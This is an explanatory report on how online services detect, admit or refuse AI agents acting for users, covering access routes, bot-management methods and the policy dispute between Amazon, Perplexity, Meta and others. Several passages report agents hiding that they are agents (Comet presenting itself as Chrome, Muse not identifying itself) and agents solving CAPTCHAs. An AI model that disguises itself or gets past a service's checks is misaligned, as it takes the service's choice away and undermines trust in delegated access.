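# How websites, banks and other services should treat AI agents acting for their users

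## How AI agents reach websites, banks and vaults, and how services respond

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that carries out tasks by acting on websites or other programs instead of only answering questions. People use agents to shop, book travel, pay bills and manage accounts, mostly on services that neither they nor the agent's maker runs, such as online shops, banks and password stores. Those services built their defences against earlier programs that copied pages, posted spam or tried stolen passwords for whoever ran them. They now have to decide how to treat a program that acts for a customer under a delegation (a grant of authority to do a stated thing in the user's name).

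Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a $60 kettle from an online retailer and to pay a $400 electricity bill from the user's bank account. Both tasks normally involve signing in and spending the user's money. If the agent buys the wrong kettle, the user can return it, but a payment to the wrong party may be hard to recover.

Whether an agent can buy its user a kettle already depends on the shop. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reported on 20 September that Amazon had blocked Meta's new assistant, citing security, privacy and transparency. Two days later, Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, wrote that Shopify, whose software runs online shops for other merchants, had let the same assistant in. On 10 November, as the holiday season approached, Marketplace (2026), in *Some retailers try blocking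 agentic AI shoppers*, reported that some retail sites were accepting agents while others were still blocking them.

### Four routes into an account

The agent can work inside the browser that the user already has open. One example is Claude in Chrome, an extension from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The user grants the extension a set of permissions, and the one named "debugger" lets Claude click buttons, type and take screenshots, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*. If the user has signed in to the retailer, the agent can use that session without being given the password. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (2025) lists stored credentials, email, calendars and financial accounts among the other things within the agent's reach. On its product page, *Claude in Chrome*, Anthropic advises users to skip banking and avoid financial transactions, though it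 also promises that Claude will wait for the user's approval before making purchases. Paying the electricity bill would clearly go against that advice, and buying the kettle arguably would too.

On this route, the agent's request looks to the retailer like the user's own. It comes from the user's home connection, through an ordinary copy of Chrome, with the same cookies (small files by which a site recognises a browser that has signed in) as the user's own visits. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026), a measurement study of seven browsing agents, notes that neither the network address nor the browser's stated name separates such an agent from a person.

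A cloud browser runs on a computer operated by the agent's maker. The one in OpenAI's ChatGPT Work keeps its own cookies and takes nothing from the browser on the user's device, so the user has to sign in again. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent pauses at the login page and the user types the password into a separate form, which sends it straight to the remote browser without the model seeing it. Notebookcheck dates this form to 25 August 2026, and until shortly before then OpenAI's documentation ruled out logins. The session outlasts the task, so a user who pays the electricity bill this way leaves a signed-in bank session on OpenAI's machine until it expires or the user clears it. Before making a payment, the agent asks the user to confirm it in the chat, but the bank has no part in that exchange.

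This visitor looks less familiar to the bank, because the request comes from a computer that the customer has probably never used to reach it, and the machine may have odd traits. Wang and colleagues found that Manus, a cloud agent that Meta offers, nearly always appeared as a Linux computer with its clock set to universal time and no fonts installed. ChatGPT's cloud browser also adds a cryptographic signature to its requests, which a site can check against a key OpenAI publishes, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*.

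A cruder method is credential sharing, in which the user gives the agent a username and password and the agent logs in as the user. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant in which users hand over the cookies from an open session, which skips the login page. A vault, meaning a password manager or other store of login details, can make the handover safer. The password manager 1Password began offering this for Claude on 16 July 2026. When Claude reaches a login page, it sends a request to the vault. The user sees which login Claude requested and approves, swaps or denies it with a fingerprint or face scan. The vault then fills in the details while Claude stops reading the page. According to 1Password, this means the password never enters the model's context. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that access lasts for one session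 and covers only the approved items.

Here the vault, which is also a service, can distinguish the agent from the customer, but the bank cannot. The bank receives the same username, password and one-time code that the customer would enter. Unless the bank adds its own check, the agent can then do anything the customer could do after logging in. For example, an agent that logs in to pay a 400-dollar bill could also change the postal address.

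The remaining route uses an API (application programming interface), a set of commands that a service offers to other programs, instead of web pages. To pay the bill, the agent would present a scoped token, a credential that permits only listed actions for a limited time and that the user can revoke without changing the password. The token could permit one payment of up to 400 dollars to this electricity company before Friday. The bank can learn more from this route than from the other three, since the token can identify the program, the account and the extent of the permission. But the bank has to build the API first, and much of the web has none. OpenAI advises users to choose a connected app over the cloud browser when an app can do the job. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a middle option, in which a website offers the agent ready-made commands, such as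 one to update a shopping cart, and the agent runs them inside the user's signed-in session.

### Three kinds of automated visitor

AI companies send out several sorts of program, and a service that lumps them together will misjudge some of them. Training crawlers collect pages in bulk to train AI models, with no user waiting for the result. OpenAI's is GPTBot and Anthropic's is ClaudeBot. Fetchers read a page because somebody has just asked a question. If the user wants to know which kettles under 60 dollars are in stock, a fetcher such as ChatGPT-User or Claude-User opens the retailer's page and brings back the text, usually without any account. An agent that acts inside an account goes further and changes something: it places the order or pays the bill. (Wang and colleagues also count search crawlers separately. These build the index behind AI search and have no user waiting either.)

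Publishers complain that crawlers take their content and load their servers without sending human readers in return. A fetcher takes one page at a time, while an account agent may take very little content but can spend a customer's money. In *The age of agents*, Cloudflare, a network company that filters traffic for many websites, similarly distinguishes a bot that works for one company from an agent that books a flight for an end user. Cloudflare's public directory records whether the operator or end users can control each bot.

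The published names match these distinctions only loosely. Google lists Google-Agent, which performs actions at a user's request, among its "user-triggered fetchers", along with a program that collects news feeds. Anthropic uses a separate name, Claude-Agent, for the browsers it hosts. An agent working in the user's own Chrome may be identified to the service only as Chrome.

### How bot management works

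Bot management is the industry's term for the tools a service uses to recognise automated visitors and admit, slow, test or refuse them. Services have good reason to use these tools. Wang and colleagues cite a figure that 51 percent of web traffic in 2024 came from bots. The malicious uses they list include mass copying, buying up scarce goods for resale, and credential stuffing, in which a program tries stolen passwords on one site after another.

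The oldest tool is robots.txt, a plain text file at the top of a site in which the owner asks named visitors to stay out of certain paths. Two lines, "User-agent: ClaudeBot" and "Disallow: /", close the whole site to Anthropic's training crawler and leave other visitors unaffected. A crawler's operator can choose whether to obey the file, which is why specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*, a guide for site owners, warns that it is "not a security boundary". The same guide reports that 13 percent of about 668,500 websites sampled in September 2026 had such rules for AI crawlers.

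AI companies disagree about whether robots.txt covers a visit that a user has asked for. Anthropic applies it to Claude-User as well as to its training crawler. OpenAI writes that the rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, because a user initiates the visit. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* dates the change to 9 December 2025, when OpenAI removed wording that had promised compliance. Google's user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file for the same reason. Because robots.txt rules address crawlers by name, they have little effect on an agent that identifies itself as an ordinary browser.

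Every web request includes that name in a line of text called the user-agent string. Google-Agent's contains the words "compatible; Google-Agent", and a site can allow or block any request that includes them. The check is easy to run but also easy to fool because, as Cloudflare reminds developers, any program can send any string. Honest agents can also be hard to identify this way. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in a public catalogue of agents, notes that some of this agent's requests carry a generic Chrome-like name beside their signature.

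Services compare the name a bot gives with the network address its request comes from. OpenAI and Google publish the addresses their bots use, so a request that uses the name ChatGPT-User but comes from another address is presumably fake. Without a published list, services can still often tell whether an address belongs to a data centre or a household, which hints at whether the visitor is a bot. This doesn't help them identify an agent running on the user's own laptop.

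Sites can also check a visitor's browser fingerprint. A script on the page reads the screen size, fonts, time zone, number of processor cores and many other features, and the combination is often distinctive. Wang and colleagues worked with 418 such features. OpenAI's cloud agent showed 13 cores and a single font, Calibri, regardless of the operating system it reported, which is an unusual combination for a shopper's computer. Agents that run on a user's machine mostly show that machine's traits, and three of them had identical fingerprints on the same Mac.

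A service can also look for signs of an agent in a visitor's behaviour, such as how many pages it opens in a minute and how it types, scrolls and moves the pointer. Wang and colleagues built a test website where agents and 56 students booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum. Some agents pasted whole phrases into a box at once, and one typed with about five thousandths of a second between keys. Agents also scrolled in jumps, where a person would have scrolled smoothly. The students were slower and far less regular. A service can collect this evidence only after the visitor has spent some time on the page.

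If the signals leave doubt, the service can set a test, such as a CAPTCHA. A CAPTCHA is a task meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, like reading distorted letters or picking out the pictures with a bus in them. Browsing agents can now solve such puzzles using the reasoning of their underlying models. Some makers limit what their tools will attempt. Anthropic writes that its crawlers will not try to get past CAPTCHAs, and OpenAI's cloud browser asks the user to take over when it gets stuck. A CAPTCHA tests only whether a person is present, so a service can't use it to find out whether a person sent the visitor.

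Many sites rely on an intermediary, such as Cloudflare or Akamai, to screen their visitors. The intermediary checks each request against its records of known bots and applies the rules that the site's owner has chosen. To admit ChatGPT's cloud browser, a retailer behind Cloudflare writes a firewall rule that matches the agent's number in Cloudflare's directory, while a retailer hosted by Vercel doesn't have to do anything, according to OpenAI's instructions. When an agent fails to place an order, the cause may therefore be the retailer's decision or a setting that nobody at the retailer has looked at. Parvez (2026), in *Why Some Websites Are Blocking AI Agents From Accessing The Web*, attributes blocking to security measures, software that mistakes the agent for a scraper, and deliberate bans. The user may have no way to tell which of these caused the failure.

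### The choices open to a service

A service can ignore the difference and handle the kettle order like any other. It can detect the agent and only keep a record, which might matter if the customer later disputes the purchase. It can limit the agent, for instance by letting it search and fill a cart but not check out, or by capping its spending. It can ask for step-up confirmation, an extra check made directly with the user. For example, the bank sends a prompt to the customer's phone showing the electricity company's name and the amount, $400, and holds the payment until the customer approves. Finally, it can refuse the agent.

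Limits and refusals aimed at agents only work on agents the service recognises, so an agent in the user's own browser may escape them. But a bank can require confirmation for every large payment without knowing who or what is making it.

People fall roughly into five groups on which of these a service should choose. The first thinks a service may refuse agents, for security or simply for business reasons, because it is entitled to decide how its own site is run. The second argues that users may do through an agent whatever they may do on their account themselves, and that the service should treat the agent as it would treat the user. The third would admit agents only if they identify themselves, so that the service knows which operator is behind a request. The fourth cares less about who is making a request than about what it would do, and wants the user to confirm any consequential action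 personally. The fifth wants a law requiring services to give agents access on set terms, instead of leaving the decision to each service.

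## The view that a service may refuse agents

On this view, the retailer selling the $60 kettle may turn the user's agent away even though the user has an account there, can pay and has asked for this purchase. Amazon stated this position in September 2026, after it blocked Muse, Meta's assistant. Its spokesperson Lara Hendrickson told Bloomberg that an application that shops at other companies' stores has to "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate", according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Hendrickson compared Muse to food delivery apps, which take orders for restaurants, and to online travel agencies, which sell airlines' seats.

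### Why a user's permission might not be enough

The argument starts from ownership. A shop's website runs on computers that the shop owns or pays for, and customers use it on the shop's terms. Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) gives customers a "limited, non-exclusive, non-transferable" licence for personal use, so they can't pass it on. Similarly, a gym can keep out a member's personal trainer, however much the member trusts the trainer. Amazon relied on this reasoning in the popup it showed to Muse's users, which described the agent's access as a breach of conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

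Supporters of this view add that the service has to deal with the consequences. A customer who receives the wrong kettle will probably complain to the retailer, not to Meta. United Airlines gave similar reasons when it announced on 11 November 2026 that it would block agents from booking tickets. *United Airlines bans AI bots from booking flights* (Delaware Public Media, 2026) reports that the airline worried agents could expose personal information or make unintended purchases. *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights* (Campbell, 2026) reports a further worry that such bookings may violate the rules of the US Department of Transportation and the Federal Aviation Administration. This could happen if a rule required the airline to show the passenger a notice and an agent clicked past it before the passenger saw it.

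Amazon is in a weaker position to argue this way, because its customers agree to accept responsibility "for all activities that occur under your account or password". Under those terms, the customer already bears the cost of an agent's mistakes. Amazon could fairly reply that it still has to handle returns and disputed card payments, but a fee or a cap on agents' orders might deal with that expense. The airline's version of the argument seems stronger, since an airline's terms can't release it from its duties to a regulator.

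Finally, a service can decide whether to admit an agent only if it knows that one has arrived. An agent that passes itself off as a person takes that choice away, even from a shop that would have admitted it on some condition, such as a spending limit. Much of Amazon's complaint about Muse concerns such concealment. Amazon says that Meta never told it Muse would visit the store, and that the agent does not identify itself while browsing.

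### What the companies have decided

Amazon's terms, dated 30 May 2025, define an agent as any software or service that takes "autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for a person or organisation. An agent must identify itself in every request, in the form "Agent/AmazonAgent". It may not imitate the speed of human typing or solve a CAPTCHA, and it must answer truthfully if the site asks whether it is a person. Even if an agent follows all these rules, Amazon may limit its access "at our sole discretion" or exclude it by asking it to stay away. ConductAtlas' *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements*, an entry in a database of companies' terms, records the same requirements on 11 August 2026, about six weeks before the Muse block.

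Amazon confirmed that it blocked Muse deliberately. It had asked Meta to leave its store out of Muse, and Meta declined. According to Constantin, Amazon told Bloomberg that it began blocking on the evening of Sunday 20 September. Besides the missing identification, Amazon objected that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details and that it scrapes account data. Meta had said at launch that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because these go into secure storage. Both companies could be right, since Meta's computers may hold a password that the model never reads. A retailer can still reasonably object to that storage.

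Amazon also complained that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages and show people products without considering their shopping history. This is a weaker reason to refuse agents, since customers may be glad to skip the recommendations, and Amazon earns advertising money from what shoppers see. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon was also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI, so the policy is not limited to Meta.

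eBay wrote its rule down in two places. In December 2025 it added a "Robot & Agent Policy" to its robots.txt file, as Modern Retail's *EBay adds new AI agent policy to its website* (2025) noticed. It then changed its user agreement, posting the new version on 20 January 2026 with effect from 20 February for existing users. Morton (2026), in *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents*, sets the old and new clauses side by side. The old one already barred robots, scrapers and "other automated means" unless eBay had given permission. The new one adds that this includes "buy-for-me agents, LLM-driven bots" (LLM stands for large language model) and any process that tries to place orders "without human review".

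In its email to users, eBay presented the change as a clarification of its rule against scraping. That description fits poorly, because an agent that buys one lamp for one person isn't copying the site in bulk. The phrase about human review might suggest that an agent which stops for the user's approval is acceptable, but the ban on "LLM-driven bots" has no such exception. eBay openly confirms the prohibition, and *eBay puts third-party AI agents on watchlist* (Mingas, 2026) reports that the company wants to preserve the buying experience of humans and stop uncontrolled bots from harming that experience and its revenue. eBay also names the companies it wants to keep out, including Perplexity, in its robots.txt file (EcommerceBytes, *eBay Bans AI Shopping Agents, Updates Arbitration Provision*), though that file is only a request.

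Yelp, which publishes reviews of local businesses, told TechCrunch in October 2026 that it allows only agents that pay for its data licensing programme, according to a Verge report quoted in Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026). In July, Axios' *Yelp partners with ChatGPT to surface reviews* (2026) had reported that Yelp was licensing its reviews, photos and business information to OpenAI. By 10 August, people could book a table through Yelp without leaving ChatGPT, according to PYMNTS's *Yelp Lets Users Book Tables From Within ChatGPT* (2026). The companies did not disclose the price of the deal. MarTech's *Yelp brings reviews and local leads to ChatGPT* adds that Yelp remains free to license its data to other AI companies.

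Yelp's policy follows from ownership more directly than Amazon's does. Reviews are Yelp's product, and a user's request doesn't entitle an agent to use them for free. But users can't buy a licence themselves, so someone who wants a table for Friday and uses a small company's agent depends on that company buying one.

There is less evidence about Delta Air Lines. According to the same report by The Verge, Delta prevents agents from booking tickets for users, but the report includes no statement or reason from the airline. Delta may have adopted a policy of refusing agents, or its bot defences may be blocking them without anyone having decided to. United, by contrast, announced its decision. Southern (2026), in *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open*, describes terms that require agents to get written permission but let search engines keep indexing public pages.

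### Tickets and places meant for people

Most of these reasons would be weaker if agents identified themselves, kept passwords safe and bought the right thing, but two grounds for refusal would remain.

One reason to refuse agents is scarcity. Suppose 50,000 people want 10,000 concert tickets and the sale opens at ten o'clock. An agent can finish the purchase while a person is still reading the seating plan, so people who use agents will take tickets from people who don't, even if every agent is honest and buys only two. Once everybody has an agent, the tickets go to the people with the fastest software. In the United States, the Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016 (the BOTS Act) makes it illegal to get around the controls a ticket seller uses to enforce purchase limits or the order of sale. Congress aimed it at resellers. The Act doesn't forbid all automated buying, and an agent that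 keeps to the limit and bypasses no controls seems to be within the law. An agent that solves a CAPTCHA that controls access to the queue might not be.

The seller could instead take requests for a day and then draw lots among verified customers, with one entry each. Speed would no longer matter, nor would it matter whether a person or an agent filled in the form. Scarcity therefore justifies refusing agents when sales are first come, first served, but it doesn't require the seller to sell that way.

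The other ground for refusing agents is that some services exist for people to deal with each other. Wikipedia banned an agent called TomWikiAssist in March 2026. Approved bots have long done routine repairs there, but their operators have to ask the other editors first. Volunteers check one another's contributions, and an agent can write faster than they can check. When editors disagree, they also expect to argue with somebody who can be persuaded and who will answer for the edit later. A dating site or a support group for the bereaved has a simpler reason to refuse agents, since its members came to talk to people.

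This ground for refusal is strong because it protects the site's other users, so it doesn't depend on the site's property rights. For the same reason, it doesn't extend to an online shop's checkout page. People don't go there to meet anyone, and an agent that buys a kettle doesn't make the shop worse for the next customer.

### Refusing a customer's choice of tool

A shop can usually decline to deal with a stranger, but the user with the kettle already has an account and a stored card there. Meta responded to the blocks by saying that "Turning away a personal agent means turning away the customer behind it," as quoted by Owen (2026) in *What websites blocking AI agents means for your work*. Perplexity, which Amazon is suing over a similar agent, argues that an agent inherits its user's permissions, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*.

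This argument has some merit. Shops don't normally choose their customers' browsers, or object if a customer has a page translated or asks a nephew to place the order. Amazon has each customer accept its conditions on behalf of household members and "others who use any Amazon Service under your account". It evidently expects other people to use the account sometimes, so the non-transferable licence seems less strict than the comparison with the gym suggested.

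Defenders of refusal reply that the customer is still welcome to buy the kettle by hand. They also argue that Muse is more than a tool because it gives another company access to the account. According to TechSpot, the agent runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, and the user's login details are kept in Meta's storage. Unlike a nephew, Meta can do this for millions of households at once, so a mistake with that storage would leave Amazon to deal with a very large number of exposed accounts.

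The second reply is strong against agents that run in the cloud. It is weaker against an agent in the user's own browser, which may never need the password, though the agent's maker will usually still receive what is on the page. Amazon's definition of an agent doesn't distinguish between the two, and its phrase "semi-autonomous action" could cover a lot of ordinary software. When Amazon introduced a similar policy for the merchants who sell through it, one asked whether GETIDA, a widely used service for claiming reimbursements, would now count as an agent. PPC Land's *Amazon's new AI agent rules shake up sellers before March 4 deadline* found no official answer in the forum.

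Hendrickson's comparison with delivery apps has a similar weakness. A delivery app presents a restaurant's menu to the public and stands between the restaurant and all of its customers. Muse as a product arguably does the same, and a restaurant may want a say in how such an app presents it. To the user, though, the agent looks more like an assistant who phones the restaurant to book a table for the boss, and restaurants don't ask for a contract with the assistant.

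Morton reports that small businesses objected to Amazon's own "Buy For Me" feature, which offers products from other merchants' websites inside the Amazon app, because Amazon had used their product data without consent. Amazon says that its listed crawlers obey robots.txt, so merchants can opt out of those. But if, as Amazon argues, a business may decide "whether or not to participate", it seems Amazon should have asked merchants before the feature went live. This doesn't refute the principle, but it suggests that Amazon should also accept refusals from other businesses.

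Another argument for refusing agents is the load they put on a site. Tori Noble, writing on Techdirt in June 2026, defends automated access to public pages, partly because comparison-shopping tools help people find the best price, but concedes that AI bots can slow sites down or knock them offline. A site under that kind of load has good reason to limit how many requests a visitor makes, although a single agent placing one order adds very little to it.

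How much a refusal harms the user depends on whether they can go elsewhere. Meta has made agreements with Walmart, Best Buy and other retailers, so a user whose Meta agent can't buy a kettle from Amazon can send the agent to one of them. But if the kettle came from Amazon and is faulty, only Amazon can take it back. Similarly, a traveller whose ticket and frequent-flyer miles are with one airline has to deal with that airline. The right to refuse seems strongest before a sale, when the two sides owe each other nothing, and much weaker once the service holds something that belongs to the user.

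### Announced and secret refusal

The arguments from ownership and contract are much weaker when the refusal is secret. A user can't agree to an unpublished rule, or avoid it by shopping elsewhere. Yet users often find out about blocks by trial and error. The Verge, as quoted by Slashdot, mentions people whose agents stopped working on Cars.com and Amtrak, and takes this as a sign that other companies could be blocking agents quietly. The failures could also be accidental, since bot defences sometimes misclassify agents as scrapers, as Parvez notes.

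Security staff have good reason not to explain why they blocked a visitor. If a site reveals that it detected the visitor by an unusual list of fonts, people who test stolen passwords will quickly change their fonts to avoid detection. The site may also be unsure whether the visitor is an agent, and may not want to wrongly accuse a human of being one.

These reasons justify keeping the method of detection secret, but not hiding the refusal itself. Amazon told Muse's users that it was refusing an unauthorised agent and which agreement it relied on, without revealing how it had recognised Muse. A site has even less excuse for hiding the refusal when an agent declares its name, because the site didn't have to detect anything. If the site is unsure whether a visitor is an agent, it can say that it suspects automation and offer the visitor a way to continue in person.

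A false explanation, such as an "out of stock" message that only agents see, is worse than no explanation. The agent will report it to the user as fact, and the user may pay more elsewhere as a result. Amazon requires agents to answer truthfully when it asks whether they are human, and a company that requires this can hardly defend lying to them.

Unintended blocks on users' agents are also becoming harder to excuse. Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* puts these agents in a separate category, so a site owner who objects only to AI training can still allow them.

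### What the view still concedes to the user

A service that claims to refuse only the agent, not the customer, has to let the customer keep the account. Amazon reserves the right to close accounts "in its sole discretion", and ConductAtlas reads the terms as allowing it to close the accounts of users who permit a non-compliant agent. If Amazon closed the account of someone who tried Muse once, it could no longer reply that this person is still welcome. The consistent course is to block the agent and let the customer keep access to their order history, refunds and stored balance.

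The customer also needs some other way to finish the task. Doing it by hand is good enough for most people buying a kettle, but it offers little to a user who turned to an agent because the page was unusable. Some services also let customers delegate access. In its UK terms, as they stood in May 2025, eBay forbids customers to share their login details but offers "Multi-user account access" for employees, agents and other authorised third parties. eBay wrote that provision for human helpers, and its newer rules would presumably still require an AI agent to have permission. Even so, the provision lets customers have somebody else act in their account without handing over the password.

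Permission is harder for a user to get than the policies suggest. eBay asks for "prior express permission" and United for written permission, but a traveller booking one flight is unlikely to negotiate with the airline, so in practice the agent's maker has to ask. A service that seriously intends to grant permission would publish where to apply and which agents it has approved, so that users can check before delegating a task.

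The timing of a refusal also matters. A user might ask an agent on Thursday to pay a $400 electricity bill due on Friday. If the service lets the agent work through six pages and then stops it without a message, the user may not learn of the refusal until they are charged a late fee. A notice on the login page would have given the user a day to pay the bill by hand.

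## The view that an agent should be treated as its user

Engineers call a web browser a "user agent", because it acts for the person who runs it. Perplexity, an AI company, relied on that phrase after Amazon demanded in October 2025 that it keep the assistant in its Comet browser out of the Amazon store. "User agents are exactly that: agents of the user," the company wrote in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping*. Perplexity also called Amazon's position "a bully tactic to scare disruptive companies", as Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported. The charge of bullying adds little, but there is a serious argument behind the remark about user agents. For the user who wants a $60 kettle, it runs as follows:

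1. The user has an account with the retailer and is entitled to buy a kettle there.
2. When the user delegates the purchase, the agent exercises the user's entitlement. It neither needs nor gains one of its own.
3. A service may not choose the tools with which its users do what they are entitled to do.
4. So the retailer may not refuse the agent merely for being an agent.

This conclusion still lets the retailer refuse an agent for what it does, such as paying with a stolen card. The most disputed claim is that a service may not choose its users' tools. A retailer can answer that the user's entitlement comes from its terms, which only ever offered purchases made by hand. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026), an economic analysis, describes the dispute similarly. Both sides accept that the retailer owns its site and that the user may buy there, but they disagree about who decides whether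 the user has to buy manually. If the retailer's terms can settle that, the user never had an entitlement that an agent could exercise, so supporters need to explain why the terms shouldn't settle it.

### Three principles for admitting agents

Pattison and colleagues, who come from philosophy, law, computer science and the AI company Imbue, give the fullest set of reasons for this view. Under their principle of delegation, people who are entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an authenticated agent, and there should be a strong presumption against blocking that agent. They compare the agent to a surrogate who makes medical decisions for a patient. A hospital that ignores the surrogate prevents the patient from exercising their own authority. The comparison is a little strained, because the patient usually can't act alone, while most people who shop through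 an agent could do so themselves.

They also take limits from agency law, the law about people who act for others. An agent owes loyalty, care and obedience to the person it acts for. If an agent buys the kettle and also copies the retailer's pages to train its maker's model, it has exceeded the authority its user gave it, and the principle no longer protects it.

Their principle of transparency places duties on both the service and the agent. The service should publish what it lets agents do, what it blocks and why, so that users can choose an agent that works there or switch to another service. The agent should identify itself and the person who authorised it, because the service has to verify a delegation before it can honour it.

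Amazon is fighting Muse and Comet. It says that Muse doesn't identify itself and that Comet presents itself as Google Chrome. If so, neither agent meets the conditions, and Amazon could turn both away until they do. But Amazon's own terms violate the same principles, because they let it exclude an agent that has followed every rule.

The principle of proportional restriction allows a service to limit agents only in response to a concrete risk. Evidence of that risk can come from past incidents, audits, or safety tests that show how a harm could happen. Pattison and colleagues then apply a three-part test that lawyers use to judge restrictions on rights. The restriction must be suited to its aim, no milder measure can achieve that aim, and the drawbacks must not outweigh the benefits.

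Suppose the retailer bans all agents because some order the wrong item and returns are expensive. A ban would reduce those returns, so it would serve the retailer's aim. It would probably fail the second part, because the retailer could instead ask the user to approve each order or charge for returns. If neither worked, the retailer would still have to weigh the money it saves against what users lose, including those who can't easily use the page themselves.

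Pattison and colleagues accept restrictions based on server load, fraud, the privacy of third parties, and safety, for example when an agent tries to buy controlled substances. They would also let a service stop an agent from doing something that would be illegal for its user, such as insider trading, as long as the restriction targets that conduct and not agents in general. Support groups and similar places may exclude agents, but only as an exception with a concrete justification. They consider Wikipedia's ban on TomWikiAssist compatible with their principles.

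They reject restrictions that keep users' data locked in, protect the service's competitive position or are based on speculation. They also say a service may not use security as a pretext for favouring its own agent. They are cautious about advertising at first, writing that protecting ad revenue "may also turn out to be" an illegitimate ground. They then state without qualification that a site's wish to preserve a particular advertising model would not justify banning agents.

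The paper lists "selective contracting" among the legitimate interests that proportionality is supposed to protect. A retailer that refuses every agent whose maker hasn't signed a deal with it is contracting selectively, so the phrase could undo much of the proposal. Such a refusal would presumably still have to pass the three-part test, but the paper doesn't explain how a preference for certain business partners could count as a concrete risk.

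### "No more, no less"

*Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes the simpler rule that an agent should inherit its user's presumption of access, "no more, no less". Anyone may browse a shop's public pages without an account, so an agent may too. A newspaper subscriber's agent may read whatever the subscriber has paid for. A person may not copy a million pages for resale, so an agent may not either. The rule doesn't cover collecting pages to train commercial models, or a single system that passes publishers' content to millions of users, because no individual does anything comparable.

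Sites would limit how much each agent takes and block only those that behave maliciously. Each agent would state in every request which agent it is, whether its user is anonymous or a subscriber, and what the visit is for. In a sample policy, a personal agent may read 100,000 tokens (fragments of text, often short words) a day for free. That is roughly 75,000 English words, more than most people would read on one site in a day, so "no more" evidently doesn't limit the agent to a human reading pace.

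The paper is also inconsistent about "no less". It argues that a subscriber's agent should need no subscription of its own, but later allows publishers such as *The New York Times* to sell paid tiers for agents separately from human subscriptions. A subscriber who has to pay again for an agent to open the same article has less access through the agent than by hand.

The two papers differ on what a bank could do if tests showed that agents often send transfers to the wrong people. Pattison and colleagues would let the bank stop agents from making transfers that customers can still make by hand, because evidence can defeat their presumption. Bandara and colleagues' rule would give the bank little basis for doing so.

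### Who acts when an agent clicks

In April 2026, two groups of organisations filed friend-of-the-court briefs (arguments from outsiders to a case) supporting Perplexity's appeal against Amazon. Amazon had sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 US law against breaking into computers.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wrote *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and three other organisations. The brief traces where requests from Perplexity's Comet browser go. Comet, running on the user's computer, fetches a page from Amazon. Its assistant, which also runs on that computer, reads the page and sends the user's instructions and some of the page's content to Perplexity's servers. The servers work out the next step and send it back. Because they never contact Amazon, EFF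 concludes that only the user contacts Amazon.

EFF also warns about giving websites a veto over the tools people use. It recalls that in 2020 Facebook threatened the developers of Friendly Social Browser under anti-hacking laws because their product changed how people experienced Facebook. The same power would let sites forbid password managers and screen readers. Shops could also use it to block price comparison, and EFF cites an estimate that undermining airfare comparison services cost travellers $7.3 billion a year.

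In *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, argue more directly that a third party which accesses information at a user's request and with the user's consent "stands in the user's shoes". They go further and write that for the purposes of this law "it is the user who acts".

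Their main worry is about journalism and research. Researchers have, for example, studied YouTube with a browser extension that recorded what volunteers watched. If a platform could make such a tool illegal by sending its developers a letter, it could stop investigations of itself. The brief cites a survey of 167 academics and researchers which found that more than 100 studies of X had been cancelled, stalled or redirected, and over half of those interviewed mentioned a fear of being sued. It also cites earlier court warnings that a broad reading of the Act could criminalize sharing passwords with family and friends.

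In August 2026, the appeals court agreed that Comet's users are the ones who access Amazon, but said it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, Eric Goldman's blog, 2026).

Both briefs are about legal liability, so they only partly support treating an agent as its user. Even if Amazon had no claim against Perplexity under an anti-hacking law, it could still be free to block Comet by technical means. EFF's account of the requests applies only to agents in the user's own browser, because an agent in a cloud browser contacts the shop from its maker's computer. The ACLU's argument would also cover cloud browsers, since it depends on the user's request and consent, not on whose machine sends the traffic.

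After the ruling, EFF welcomed the court's description of the assistant as "a tool, not a person". That description helps Perplexity but fits badly with the idea of delegation, because a tool has no authority to exceed. If a user's tool orders ten kettles instead of one, the user has ordered ten kettles, just as if they had mistyped the quantity. A human delegate who did this would have exceeded their instructions, and the user could reasonably blame them.

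Pattison and colleagues compare the agent to a surrogate in one passage and to a browser in another. Either comparison may be right, but a user who gets a retailer to admit an agent as a mere tool can't fairly claim afterwards that the agent acted without authority. Most people could accept that when the agent is buying a kettle, but they might hesitate if it were paying bills from their bank account.

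### Browsers, ad blockers and assistants

Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a blog post by a writer who used to work at Mozilla, argues that an agent should be treated like a browser. Website owners have long wanted browsers to show pages exactly as designed, while users have wanted to translate them, enlarge the text or remove the ads. The web's main standards body tells designers to put users' needs "above all". A user of Perplexity's Comet browser can have its assistant skip Amazon's sponsored products, and may well have chosen Comet for that reason.

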